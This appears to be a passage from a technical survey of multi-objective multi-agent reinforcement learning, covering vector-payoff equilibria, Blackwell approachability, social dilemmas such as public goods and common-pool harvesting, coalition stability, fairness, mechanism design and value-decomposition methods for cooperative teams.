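The two players in the (Im)balancing act game receive identical payoffs but want different things. Conversely, players with exactly opposite payoffs may agree on what they want. With a single reward per player, a game is zero-sum if the two rewards always add up to zero. With reward vectors, we can require this of each objective separately, so that one player receives −**p** whenever the other receives **p**. Even then, the players' utilities need not add up to zero.

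Suppose the first player cares only about objective 1 and the second only about objective 2. If **p** = (1, 0), the first player gains 1 and the second loses nothing it cares about. If **p** = (0, 1), the first player gains nothing and the second loses 1, so both prefer (1, 0). More generally, if two opponents weigh the objectives differently, the single-number game between them may not be zero-sum, a point that goes back to *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs* (Shapley and Rigby, 1959).

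A small invented game gives an extreme example of this. The table lists player 1's payoff vectors, and player 2 receives the negative of each.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| **Player 1 plays B** | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

If both players put a weight of 0.8 on objective 1, player 1 gets 0.8 when their choices match and 0.2 when they differ, while player 2 gets −0.8 and −0.2. Player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ, so in the only equilibrium both choose at random. If player 2 instead puts the 0.8 on objective 2, it gets −0.2 when they match and −0.8 when they differ, so both opponents want to match.

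### Stable outcomes when the weights are unknown

Shapley's work on these games began with a military problem. Rigby recalls that an operations research group had modelled a struggle over the movement of troops, in which each pair of strategies produced a delay and a number of losses. To solve the game, the group needed an exchange rate between delay and losses, but every attempt to estimate one failed. So the group solved the game for several arbitrary weightings, which Rigby found unsatisfactory.

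Shapley's alternative, the Pareto-Nash equilibrium, needs no exchange rate between objectives. He defined it for two players and a single state, and had already proved its link to strictly positive weights in a RAND text with the same title (Shapley, 1956). Lin and colleagues extended the result to games with many states, where a player's value is no longer linear in its policy. They therefore described a policy by how often it leads the player to each state and action. The value vector is linear in those frequencies, so Shapley's kind of argument still applies.

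A learning algorithm also needs a measure of how far the players are from such an equilibrium. One natural measure is the largest amount by which any player could improve all its objectives at once by changing only its own policy. It is zero exactly at weak Pareto-Nash equilibria, where no player can make such an improvement. Some of these are not Pareto-Nash equilibria. For example, a player who gets (0, 0) and could get (1, 0) would gain nothing on the second objective, so the measure can be 0 even though (1, 0) dominates (0, 0). Lin and colleagues therefore work mostly with the weak equilibria. When the game is known, one linear program per player computes the measure.

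The obvious objection to the Pareto-Nash equilibrium is that too many outcomes qualify. Rigby noted that with K + 1 objectives the equilibria form a set with 2K free parameters, since each player has K weights to vary, so five objectives would give eight parameters. In the matching game above, every pair of strategies qualifies, as in the (Im)balancing act game, because the two objectives have a constant sum. A learner that aims only for a Pareto-Nash equilibrium could stop at any pair of strategies in that game, whether the players are rivals or partners.

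Rigby replied that a vector payoff reflects an unanswered question about what the players value, so we shouldn't expect a theory to produce a single solution. The set of solutions may also cover only a small part of the possible strategies, in which case it narrows down which weightings are worth comparing.

Filtering for Pareto-Nash equilibria is safe under SER if each player's utility rises strictly with every objective. Any change that improved one objective without worsening another would then also raise the player's utility, so every SER equilibrium passes the filter. Under ESR, the filter can reject an outcome that a player prefers. It would reject (4, 4) because a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) averages (5, 5), even for the user who found every run of the coin flip worthless. Lin and colleagues treat a similar case as an objection to ESR, but for a player who has to live with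 each single run, it seems at least as strong an objection to the Pareto-Nash equilibrium.

Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can prepare for weights that they learn only later. In one of the four environments, two agents race to collect red items near the start and blue items in a far corner. Depending on the weights, they either specialise in different colours or compete for the same one. The researchers trained five methods with ten random seeds each and tested them on 60 random sets of weights per seed. Their method, which explores before it knows any weights, had the highest average utility in all four environments and left the agents the least to gain by deviating. It reached the states that mattered for other weights in 30% to 48% of training episodes, compared with less than 0.05% for the methods without guided exploration. However, the environments contained options that random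 exploration rarely finds, and the advantage disappeared when those options were easy to reach.

### A result that no opponent can prevent

A player who does not know what its opponent wants can also aim for a result that holds whatever the opponent does, instead of trying to predict the opponent. For a single objective, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that each player in a zero-sum game has a fixed, possibly randomised, strategy that secures a certain value even if the opponent knows the strategy in advance.

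A player with several objectives has no single minimum payoff to guarantee. In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, Blackwell (1956) instead used a target set C of acceptable payoff vectors and asked when a player can approach it. C is approachable if the player has a strategy that shrinks the distance between its average payoff vector and C to zero over repeated plays, whatever the opponent does.

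In an invented example, a guard watches one of two sites each night and a burglar visits one. A site suffers damage of 1 if the burglar visits it while it is unguarded. The guard wants average damage of at most 0.25 at each site, but no fixed strategy guarantees this. If the guard watches site 1 with probability q, a burglar who always visits site 1 causes average damage of 1 − q per night, and one who always visits site 2 causes q. At least one of these is 0.5 or more.

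Blackwell's theorem covers target sets that are closed and convex, meaning that they include their boundary and every straight line between two of their points. Such a set is approachable exactly when a player who knew the opponent's mixed strategy in advance could keep the expected payoff inside it. The guard could do this by watching site 1 with the same probability y that the burglar visits it. The expected damage at each site is then y(1 − y), which never exceeds 0.25. The limit can't be lower, because a burglar who chooses each site with equal probability causes expected total damage of 0.5 whatever the guard does.

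Blackwell's own condition looks different. It concerns half-spaces, the regions on one side of a straight line (or of a plane, with three objectives). For every half-space that contains C, the player needs a mixed action that keeps the expected payoff in that half-space against every action of the opponent. If x and y are the players' mixed actions and **f** is the payoff vector, this means that for every direction **u**

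$$\min_{x}\max_{y}\; \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{f}(x,y) \;\le\; \max_{\mathbf{c}\in C}\; \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{c}$$

*Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) proves that the two conditions are equivalent. Multiplying the payoffs by **u** produces an ordinary zero-sum game, in which knowing the opponent's strategy in advance gives no advantage, by the minimax theorem.

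The half-space condition is the useful one in practice because it leads directly to a rule for steering the average:

1. Compute the average payoff vector so far. If it is in C, take any action.
2. Otherwise, find the nearest point of C and the direction **u** from that point to the average.
3. Draw the line through the nearest point at right angles to **u**. Choose a mixed action that keeps the expected next payoff on C's side of this line, whatever the opponent does.
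4. Play, add the new payoff to the average and start again.

Suppose that after ten nights site 1 has suffered damage four times and site 2 three times. The average is (0.4, 0.3), the nearest acceptable point is (0.25, 0.25), and **u** = (0.15, 0.05). The guard now watches site 1 with probability 0.75 and site 2 with probability 0.25, in proportion to their excess damage. The expected weighted damage is then 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375 for a visit to site 1 and 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375 for a visit to site 2. Both are below 0.05, the weighted damage at the nearest acceptable point.

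The distance to the target was 0.158. Adding the expected damage of the eleventh night reduces it to 0.138 if the burglar visits site 1 and to 0.146 if the burglar visits site 2. The actual damage on an unlucky night can still move the average away from the target.

Kroer (2020), in *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching*, gives a short proof that the rule works. Let dₜ be the distance after t rounds, **f̄**ₜ the average payoff and **c**ₜ the nearest point of C. Then

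$$(t+1)^2 d_{t+1}^2 \;\le\; t^2 d_t^2 + \|\mathbf{f}_{t+1}-\mathbf{c}_t\|^2 + 2t\,(\bar{\mathbf{f}}_t-\mathbf{c}_t)\cdot(\mathbf{f}_{t+1}-\mathbf{c}_t)$$

Step 3 of the rule ensures that the last term is never positive. If all payoffs and the whole target lie within distance 1 of the origin, the middle term is at most 4. So T²d² grows by at most 4 per round, and after T rounds the distance is at most 2/√T. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound 2L/√T for payoff vectors of length up to L. For the guard, the distance is at most 0.1 after 400 nights and 0.02 after 10,000, apart from random variation between nights, whose effect on the average also shrinks over time.

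Approachability is tied to regret, which measures how much worse a learner did than the best fixed choice in hindsight. Abernethy and colleagues show how to convert any approachability algorithm into one whose average regret vanishes, and vice versa. Lee and colleagues add a third equivalent aim, which is to make the average slope of the learner's losses go to zero. One practical result is low-regret algorithms that don't require the size of the losses or the number of rounds in advance.

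### Steering through a game with many states

The guard faces the same choice every night, but in a stochastic game, actions also change the state, and a learner may not know how. *Approachability in Stackelberg Stochastic Games with Vector Costs* (Kalathil, Borkar and Jain, 2014) gave a learning algorithm for games in which one player moves after seeing the other's choice. *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) later covered simultaneous moves and bounded how many episodes the learner needs.

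In Yu and colleagues' setting, each episode has H steps and starts in the same state. There are finitely many states and actions. At each step, both players see the state and act simultaneously, and the learner then sees the opponent's action. The opponent may follow any policy and change it between episodes. The learner knows the reward vectors, an assumption Yu and colleagues make only for simplicity, but not the transition probabilities. It aims to bring the vector of total rewards per episode, averaged over episodes, into a closed, convex target set.

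Their algorithm, MOMA, keeps a direction **θ** that has the same role as **u** in Blackwell's rule. Before each episode, it takes the dot product of every reward vector with **θ**, which gives a zero-sum game with scalar costs. It solves this game backwards from the last step, using its current estimates of the transitions, and plays its own strategy from the solution. After the episode, it updates the estimates and the average, then sets **θ** to point from the nearest point of the target to the new average. A version that needs less computation adjusts **θ** by a small gradient step, without finding the nearest point.

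A learner that relied on its early estimates might never visit the states it needs. MOMA therefore subtracts a bonus from the estimated cost of each combination of state and actions. The bonus shrinks as visits to that combination add up, so rarely tried combinations have lower estimated costs and the learner tries them.

With high probability, the distance between the average **W** after K episodes and the target C satisfies

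$$\mathrm{dist}(\mathbf{W}^K, C) \;\le\; \delta + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\min\{d,S\}\; d\, H^4 S A B\, \iota}{K}}\right)$$

Here d is the number of objectives, S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions of the two players, and ι is a logarithmic factor. δ is how far one would have to expand the target to make it approachable, so it is 0 if the target is already approachable. The learner doesn't need to know δ. As in Blackwell's theorem, halving the distance to the target takes four times as many episodes. Several opponents count as one who picks a combined action, so three opponents with five actions each give B = 125.

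If the opponents never change their policies, they become part of the environment. B then drops out of the bound, H⁴ becomes H³, and the learner can minimise a convex cost while approaching the target. Even in this easier case, Yu and colleagues determined the best possible dependence on the number of objectives only up to a factor of √d.

Later work has changed how the agent learns. In *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent plays the same kind of game but first explores without rewards. *An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025) drops episodes and replaces the table of states with a policy with adjustable parameters. The second player is again arbitrary.

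### Security or stability

Playing for a guaranteed payoff can mean giving up a higher one when the opponent isn't really hostile. In the matching game, a player 1 who puts a weight of 0.8 on objective 1 can secure 0.5 by choosing at random, and no strategy secures more. If player 2 cares mostly about objective 2, both players prefer to match, and player 1 would then get 0.8. A learner that plays only for the guarantee gets 0.5 instead, and player 2 is also worse off.

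Relying on an equilibrium also has drawbacks. Suppose the guard minimises total damage and believes that the burglar gives damage a weight of 0.9 at site 1 and 0.1 at site 2. In the only equilibrium, the guard watches site 1 nine nights out of ten and the burglar picks either site with equal probability. The average damage per night is then 0.05 at site 1 and 0.45 at site 2. This outcome is stable but exceeds the limit of 0.25 at site 2. If the guard is wrong and the burglar always visits site 2, the average damage there rises to 0.9. Under Blackwell's rule it would settle at 0.25 or less.

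Blackwell's rule also doesn't exploit a weak opponent. If a burglar always visits site 1, a guard could prevent all damage by always watching that site. But the rule allows any action once the average is inside the target, so damage may stay at 0.25. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) draws the same distinction for single rewards. A learner measured against the equilibrium value only has to avoid being exploited, while one measured against the best policy in hindsight must also exploit its opponent's mistakes.

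That stronger aim may be unachievable in sequential games. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025) cites a proof that regret in zero-sum games with unknown transitions must grow at least like the smaller of √(2ᴴT) and T, where H is the number of steps per episode and T is the number of episodes. With 20-step episodes, regret can therefore grow in proportion to T for roughly the first million episodes. Yu and colleagues settled for the weaker comparison for this kind of reason.

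Some work falls between the two aims. *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (2022) notes that most results on regret against arbitrary opponents are negative, and instead studies learners who all use the same algorithm. Each can then keep its own regret low, but this guarantee fails against an opponent who learns some other way. *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games* (2026) goes further and lets a player influence how its opponent adapts. The player's true weights stay fixed, but it may learn with different ones, chosen from a finite list. In the experiments, this could produce better results, judged by the true weights, than learning with any fixed weights.

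## Self-interested agents that share a resource or form a group

Unlike a guard and a burglar, boats that fish the same lake or firms that could bid for a contract together would often all do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to leave the effort to the others. Game theorists call this a social dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example, and the public goods game extends it to any number of players.

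### The public goods game

Each of n players has c coins and either puts them all in a common pot or keeps them. The game multiplies the pot by a factor f and gives every player an equal share, including those who kept their coins. If aⱼ is 1 for a player who contributes and 0 for one who doesn't, player i receives

$$r_i = \frac{f}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c\,a_j \;+\; c\,(1-a_i)$$

A player gets back f/n coins for each coin it contributes. If f is between 1 and n, this is less than one coin, so a player always earns more by keeping its coins, although the group earns f coins for each one contributed.

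Suppose two players have 4 coins each and f is 1.5. If both contribute, the pot grows from 8 to 12 and each gets 6. If only one contributes, the pot grows from 4 to 6, so the contributor ends up with 3 coins and the other player with 3 + 4 = 7. If neither contributes, each has 4. Keeping the coins earns a player one more coin whatever the other does, so both keep them and end up with 4 instead of 6.

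Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, made this a multi-objective game by treating the two terms of the formula as separate objectives. The first is the player's share of the pot and the second is what it kept. Both go to the same player, but because the shares are equal, the first also measures how well the group has done. The utility function raises the average return from the pot, g^C, to a power β and adds the average return from kept coins, g^I:

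$$u_i = (g_i^{C})^{\beta_i} + g_i^{I}$$

When β = 1, this is the ordinary game. Orzan and colleagues call agents with a higher β risk-seeking and those with a lower β risk-averse, because contributing is risky when the payoff depends on the multiplier and on what the other players do. The table gives the utilities in the two-player example.

| Own choice | Other's choice | (from pot, kept) | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 0.5 |
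|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | Contribute | (6, 0) | 6 | 36 | 2.4 |
| Keep | Contribute | (3, 4) | 7 | 13 | 5.7 |
| Contribute | Keep | (3, 0) | 3 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Keep | Keep | (0, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With β = 2, contributing is better whatever the other player does, so there is no longer a dilemma. With β = 0.5, both players prefer to keep their coins, and even mutual contribution looks worse to them than mutual keeping. (Under SER they do slightly better by contributing very rarely, because the first few coins from the pot raise utility steeply.)

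Orzan and colleagues measured the damage from selfish play by the price of anarchy, the highest possible total utility divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. In the example with β = 1, it is 12/8, or 1.5. In their two-player games, it was 1, meaning no loss, for β below 0.5 and again once β was high enough. Selfish play therefore lowered total utility only at intermediate values of β, although players with a low β still ended up with fewer coins than they could have had.

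I would be misleading to read all of this as an effect of risk, since nothing in the two-player table is uncertain.

The exponent changes how much a coin from the pot counts relative to a coin the player keeps, by an amount that depends on the units. If the players count in tens of coins, each starts with 0.4. With β = 2, mutual contribution is then worth 0.36 and mutual keeping 0.4, and keeping is again the better choice whatever the other player does. Under SER, the exponent applies to the average return, so a steady pot and a fluctuating one with the same average have the same utility, whereas a risk-averse agent would prefer the steady one.

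### Learning when the multiplier is uncertain

In the learning experiments, four agents at a time, drawn from a pool of 20, played ten rounds with 4 coins each. The multiplier f was between 0.5 and 6.5 and changed from one group of rounds to the next. This range includes games in which contributing reduces the group's total coins (f below 1), true dilemmas, and games in which contributors get back more than they put in (f above 4). Each agent saw the multiplier and the others' previous actions, and used a neural network to estimate a separate action value for each objective. In half of the conditions, the agents saw the multiplier with added random noise (standard deviation 2).

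Without noise, agents with β = 1 learned to contribute when f was above 4 and to keep their coins when it was below 1. In between, they contributed some of the time. With β = 0.5, they moved strongly towards keeping their coins in every game, even at f = 6.5, where four players would each get 26 coins if they all contributed but have only 4 if they all kept their coins. With β of 2 or more, contributions rose sharply in all the games, even at f = 0.5, where the pot is halved and contributing leaves the group with fewer coins.

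Noise raised contributions in the games where an individual did better by keeping, except among the agents with β = 0.5. Misreadings explain part of this. An agent that reads a multiplier of 1.5 as above 4 contributes by mistake, and noise of this size causes such a misreading about one time in ten. But the noise should make 6.5 look like less than 4 just as often, and in populations with mixed values of β, Orzan and colleagues found no drop in contributions in the cooperative games. Orzan, Acar and colleagues had already studied noisy multipliers with a single reward in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024). They point out that such uncertainty tends to reduce contributions in groups of people, so the learners are a poor model of human players in this respect.

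In the mixed populations, each agent's β was drawn from a normal distribution around 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, cooperation broke down at multipliers of 3.5 and 6.5, although the average agent was neutral. Wider distributions led to more contributions in every game. However, a standard deviation of 3 gives more than a third of agents a negative β on average. These agents lose utility as the pot grows, so it is hard to say what attitude to risk such a population represents.

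### Harvesting a shared stock

The public goods game starts afresh each round, but overfishing this year leaves fewer fish for the next. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied this problem with agents that collect apples on a grid. Each agent had a single reward, the apples it collected. An empty spot regrows an apple with a probability that depends on how many apples lie within two squares:

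| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| More than 4 | 0.1 |

A patch that loses its last apple therefore stays bare until the episode ends at step 1,000. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps, which does not directly change either agent's reward.

A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Several agents that learned independently went through three phases:

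1. For about 900 episodes they wandered and collected apples inefficiently, which left plenty to regrow.
2. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
3. From about episode 1,500 they increasingly used the beam on one another. With fewer agents harvesting at any time, the stock recovered, and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level.

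Total reward alone would make the third phase look like a return to the first. Perolat and colleagues therefore measured four outcomes: efficiency (total reward per step), sustainability (the average time at which agents collect their apples), peace (how many agents are in play and not removed by the beam), and equality. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

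$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R^i - R^j|}{2N\sum_{i} R^i}$$

Here Rⁱ is agent i's total reward and N is the number of agents. If one of two agents collects 5 apples and the other collects 1, E is 1 − 8/24, or about 0.67. If each collects 3, E is 1. In the third phase, efficiency and sustainability rose while peace fell.

Exclusion had a similar drawback. When only one of twelve agents could use the beam, it defended a small territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others, who generally depleted the rest of the map. When all could use the beam, walled regions with a single entrance led to greater inequality, because the first agent to learn how to guard a region could keep most of the apples for a long time. Late in training, each agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, but the average harvest was highest when seven agents did not use it.

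Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial and error alone may sometimes protect a commons. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, warn that agents that each pursue their own reward can also over-exploit a shared resource or fall into persistent conflict. They argue for steering the group's behaviour instead of only observing what emerges.

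Caftory and colleagues used the social measures as training targets. Their method compares pairs of episodes by a chosen measure, such as equality or peace, and trains a shared neural network to assign higher rewards to behaviour from the better episode. The agents learn from these predicted rewards but still act on what they see locally. In the harvesting game, this brought their behaviour closer to the chosen measure than the ordinary rewards did, and it also worked for combinations of measures. However, the agents are no longer self-interested in the original sense, because the designer has replaced their rewards. Caftory and colleagues tested the method only in this game and call it a proof of concept.

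### How much of its own reward an agent can keep

A milder change leaves the agents' rewards in place and makes them share. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a suite of nine social dilemmas that trains agents at least 50 times faster than an older suite, include a method called reward exchange. Each agent keeps a proportion s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

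$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

This is a linear utility over two objectives, one's own reward and the average reward of everyone else. In the public goods game, a contributed coin costs its owner 1 − f/n and brings every other player f/n. Contributing therefore pays when

$$-s\left(1-\frac{f}{n}\right) + (1-s)\frac{f}{n} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s < \frac{f}{n}$$

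In the two-player example, the limit is 0.75, so each player can keep almost three quarters of its reward and still have a reason to contribute. With four players and the same multiplier, the limit is 0.375. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) estimates this limit by training agents in games too complex for such a calculation, including the apple harvest.

Guo and colleagues also include agents that lose utility when the ratio between the others' average reward and their own differs from a target. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) likewise gives agents preferences taken from social psychology and behavioural economics. All these methods assume that someone can decide what the agents will value. Agents with different owners would have to agree to the change first.

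### Groups that may never settle

Agents that can sign binding agreements must decide whom to sign with. Rădulescu and colleagues describe a simple model of this choice, the multi-criteria coalition formation game. Every possible group of agents, or coalition, has a known reward vector. All members of a coalition receive the same vector, and each values it with its own utility function. The agents must divide themselves into coalitions that will last.

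A division is core stable if no set of agents could form a new coalition that all of them strictly prefer to their current ones. It is individually stable if no agent would rather be alone or join another coalition whose members would all accept it.

With one objective, a core-stable division always exists. It can be built by forming the coalition with the highest reward, whose members cannot do better elsewhere, and repeating this with the remaining agents until none are left. With two objectives, the agents may disagree about which coalition is best, so this procedure can fail at the first step. Igarashi and Roijers proved that there may then be no core-stable or individually stable division, even if all utilities are linear and the agents' weights are almost identical.

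In an invented example, three builders, Ada, Ben and Cai, care about profit and reputation, and put weights of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 on profit. They can work alone, in pairs or all together.

| Coalition | (profit, reputation) | Ada | Ben | Cai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | (99, 299) | 201 | 199 | |
| Ben and Cai | (200, 200) | | 200 | 200 |
| Ada and Cai | (299, 99) | 197 | | 201 |
| One builder alone | (50, 50) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
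| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Ada works with Ben, Ben would rather work with Cai, who is alone and accepts. Cai would then rather work with Ada, who is now alone and accepts. But Ada prefers Ben, who is now alone and accepts, and the cycle starts again. If all three work alone, any two want to team up, and if all three work together, each would rather leave. None of the five possible divisions is stable in either sense.

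The survey states the theorem for any positive number of players, but the theorem holds only for three or more. Two players always have a stable outcome. They stay together unless one strictly prefers to be alone, in which case they separate. For more than three players, we can extend the example by adding builders who make any coalition they join worthless.

The gains that drive the cycle are small. Ben leaves Ada for one extra point out of 200, so a two-point penalty for switching would keep them together. As the agents' weights get closer, these gains must shrink relative to the differences between the reward vectors. This may be one reason why, as the survey also reports, Igarashi and Roijers could often find individually stable divisions in practice by asking agents about their preferences. When the survey appeared, it was an open question whether this also works with non-linear utilities,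 or while agents are still learning what each coalition is worth.

### A minimal test of fairness

Agents that can make binding agreements still have to choose an outcome, though it doesn't need to be stable. Suppose each objective is one agent's payoff, and two agents can have either (5, 1) or (3, 3). Neither vector Pareto-dominates the other and both add up to 6, but many people would call (3, 3) fairer.

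Lorenz dominance captures this judgement. To apply it, sort each vector from lowest to highest and replace every entry with the running total:

$$(5,1) \to (1,\,1+5) = (1,6), \qquad (3,3) \to (3,\,3+3) = (3,6)$$

One vector Lorenz-dominates another if, with each sorted from smallest to largest, its running totals Pareto-dominate the other's. For example, (3, 3) Lorenz-dominates (5, 1) because (3, 6) Pareto-dominates (1, 6). Under this test, a transfer from a richer agent to a poorer one is an improvement if it is smaller than the difference between them, since transferring the whole difference would only swap their values.

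The test is minimal because it never requires the group to give up any of its total for the sake of equality. If the first option were (6, 1), its running totals would be (1, 7), neither vector would dominate the other, and the agents would have to negotiate. In the two-player public goods game, however, the test selects a single outcome. Mutual contribution gives (6, 6), with running totals of (6, 12), compared with (3, 10) for (7, 3) and (4, 8) for (4, 4). Mutual contribution therefore dominates every other outcome, including (7, 3), which Pareto dominance alone could not rule out.

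Lorenz dominance assumes that a point is worth the same to every agent. Rădulescu and colleagues define it for average returns, so a coin flip between (6, 0) and (0, 6) counts as perfectly equal, although every run leaves one agent with nothing. Agents also have no reason to keep an agreement just because it passes the test. In the public goods game, each player could still gain a coin by keeping its own, so the agreement depends on a contract or on the threat of exclusion from later agreements.

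### Payments that make honesty worthwhile

The planner who split the taxi fare between Xenia and Yusuf knew how each weighed cost and time. If the planner had had to ask, either could have exaggerated how much they cared about cost in the hope of a lower fare. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, studies how to remove this incentive. The designer chooses a measure of social welfare and a system of payments under which no agent gains by misreporting its preferences.

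Suppose a city wants to repair a road and cares about cost and traffic delays. Contractor A would need 10 days at a cost of 50, and contractor B would need 20 days at a cost of 40. Only the contractors know their costs. The city counts each day of delay as a cost of 2, so A's bid totals 70 and B's totals 80. A wins, and the city pays it 60, the highest cost A could have reported without losing to B.

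A makes a profit of 10, and neither A nor B can gain by misreporting its cost. If A reported 58, its payment would not change, and if it reported 65, A would lose the contract. B could win by reporting 25, but the city would then pay it only 30, which is less than its true cost.

The same rule works for any fixed weight on delay. If a day counts as only 0.5, B wins and the city pays it 45. In a real road maintenance application that the survey describes, the planners could therefore compute a convex coverage set first and choose the weights afterwards, as if the contractors were a fully cooperative team. But the guarantee holds for each set of weights separately, so if the city chooses the weights after seeing the bids, a contractor might gain by bidding to influence that choice.

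Mechanisms of this kind usually require optimal or nearly optimal solutions. Suppose the city saves effort by considering only the bid with the lowest reported cost. An honest A then loses to B, even though A's total is lower. If A reports 39 instead, it wins and still gets 60 under the payment rule, so A gains by lying. Choosing between two bids is easy, but with many agents and many time steps, a learned policy may be far from optimal without anyone knowing.

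The agents must also be able to state their preferences exactly. A contractor may know its exact costs but be unable to say how much profit it would give up for a better reputation. An agent with several objectives may therefore misreport its utility even if it tries to be truthful. Mechanisms exist for some restricted cases. One applies to agents that maximise a single objective as long as their other objectives reach fixed thresholds. Another charges each driver for the delay it causes to others, and leads drivers with different weights on time and money to the best overall traffic pattern, provided they all use the same learning method.

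A planner can also learn its rules by trial and error, without asking for preferences. Caftory and colleagues describe an earlier project, the AI Economist, in which a planner learned to set tax rates while self-interested agents learned to earn income under those rates. The taxes improved the balance between equality and productivity, but some agents learned to game them. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies a similar planner for overlapping local resources, where agents that run short no longer have enough to cooperate.

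## Teams that share one set of rewards

The drones in a search party or the robots in a warehouse usually have one owner, so they can all receive the same reward vector and serve the same utility function. The only conflict is then between the objectives, whereas contractors who bid for the same road repair also compete with each other for profit. Researchers have studied this shared-reward setting more than any other with several learning agents and several objectives.

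An equilibrium is too weak a goal for a team that shares one set of rewards. In an invented example, two cleaning robots work a two-hour shift. Robot A can wash 3 floors or 1 window an hour, and robot B can wash 1 floor or 3 windows. If each spends one hour on floors and one on windows, they finish 4 floors and 4 windows. This is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, because neither robot can increase one total by changing only its own schedule without reducing the other. But if A washes only floors and B only windows, they finish 6 of each. A better goal for a team is therefore the Pareto front of its joint policies, or a coverage set.

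### Too many joint actions and too little information

A single controller for both robots would easily find the better arrangement, but the number of joint actions multiplies with each added agent. Five agents with four actions each have 4⁵ = 1,024 joint actions. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of combat tasks built from a strategy game, with up to 27 agents.

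A controller would also need every agent's observations at every step. In the StarCraft tasks, each combat unit has its own agent, which acts only on its own local observations.

Agents that learn separately avoid both problems, but each agent's teammates change their behaviour as they learn, so an action that used to work may stop working. A shared reward also doesn't show which agents earned it. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) mentions the "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent that contributes little still collects high rewards because its teammates do well.

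### Training together and acting alone

The standard compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, often in simulation, the learning program can use every agent's observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent keeps only its policy, which takes just that agent's own observations as input.

One family of methods, value decomposition, builds the team's action value out of one value per agent. In the simplest version, VDN, the team value is a sum:

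$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i} Q_i(o_i, a_i)$$

Here oᵢ is what agent i observes and aᵢ is its action. The program compares only the total with the team's reward, and adjusts all the individual values to reduce the error in the total. Each agent then takes the action with the highest individual value. These choices also maximise the total, so five agents with four actions each compare 20 values altogether instead of 1,024.

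QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, which can use the full state during training. The only restriction is that the total must never fall when an individual value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

This is enough for the agents' separate choices to maximise the total. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies QMIX to the StarCraft tasks.

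The restriction also limits what the mixing network can represent. Suppose two robots score 1 if they start in different rooms and 0 if they start in the same room. The better room for one robot depends on where the other goes, which a sum of separate values can't express. If the robots try all four combinations equally often, the best-fitting sum gives each combination 0.5, so they learn nothing about where to go. QMIX's best fit gives 1 to one of the two good combinations and ⅓ to each of the other three. The robots then go to different rooms, although QMIX badly undervalues the other good combination.

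Other methods train each agent's policy directly using a critic, a network that estimates values from all agents' observations and sometimes their actions. The agents need the critic only during training. MAPPO, a common baseline, works this way.

### One value for each objective

With several objectives, an agent's network can output a vector of values for each action, and the program can mix the agents' values separately for each objective. The network can also take the objective weights as an input, so that one trained network covers many trade-offs and the owner can change the weights without retraining the team. MO-MIX, published by Hu, Luo and colleagues in 2023, was an early deep-learning method of this kind. Li and colleagues describe it as combining agent networks that depend on the weights, parallel mixing networks, and an exploration strategy meant to spread the policies along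 the Pareto front.

With vectors, it is harder to be sure that separate choices add up to the best joint action. If the total for each objective is a plain sum and the utility function is linear, each agent can safely apply the owner's weights to its own values:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \sum_i \mathbf{Q}_i = \sum_i \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}_i$$

Applying QMIX's restriction to each objective separately does not guarantee that the agents' individual best actions form the best joint action. Suppose an agent's two actions have the values (1, 0) and (0, 2), and both weights are 0.5. The agent prefers the second action. But if the mixing network multiplies the first objective by ten and leaves the second unchanged, the team would gain (10, 0) from the first action and only (0, 2) from the second, so the agent has made the wrong choice. In *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent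 Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that MO-MIX relies on the strong assumption that individual best actions do form the best joint action.

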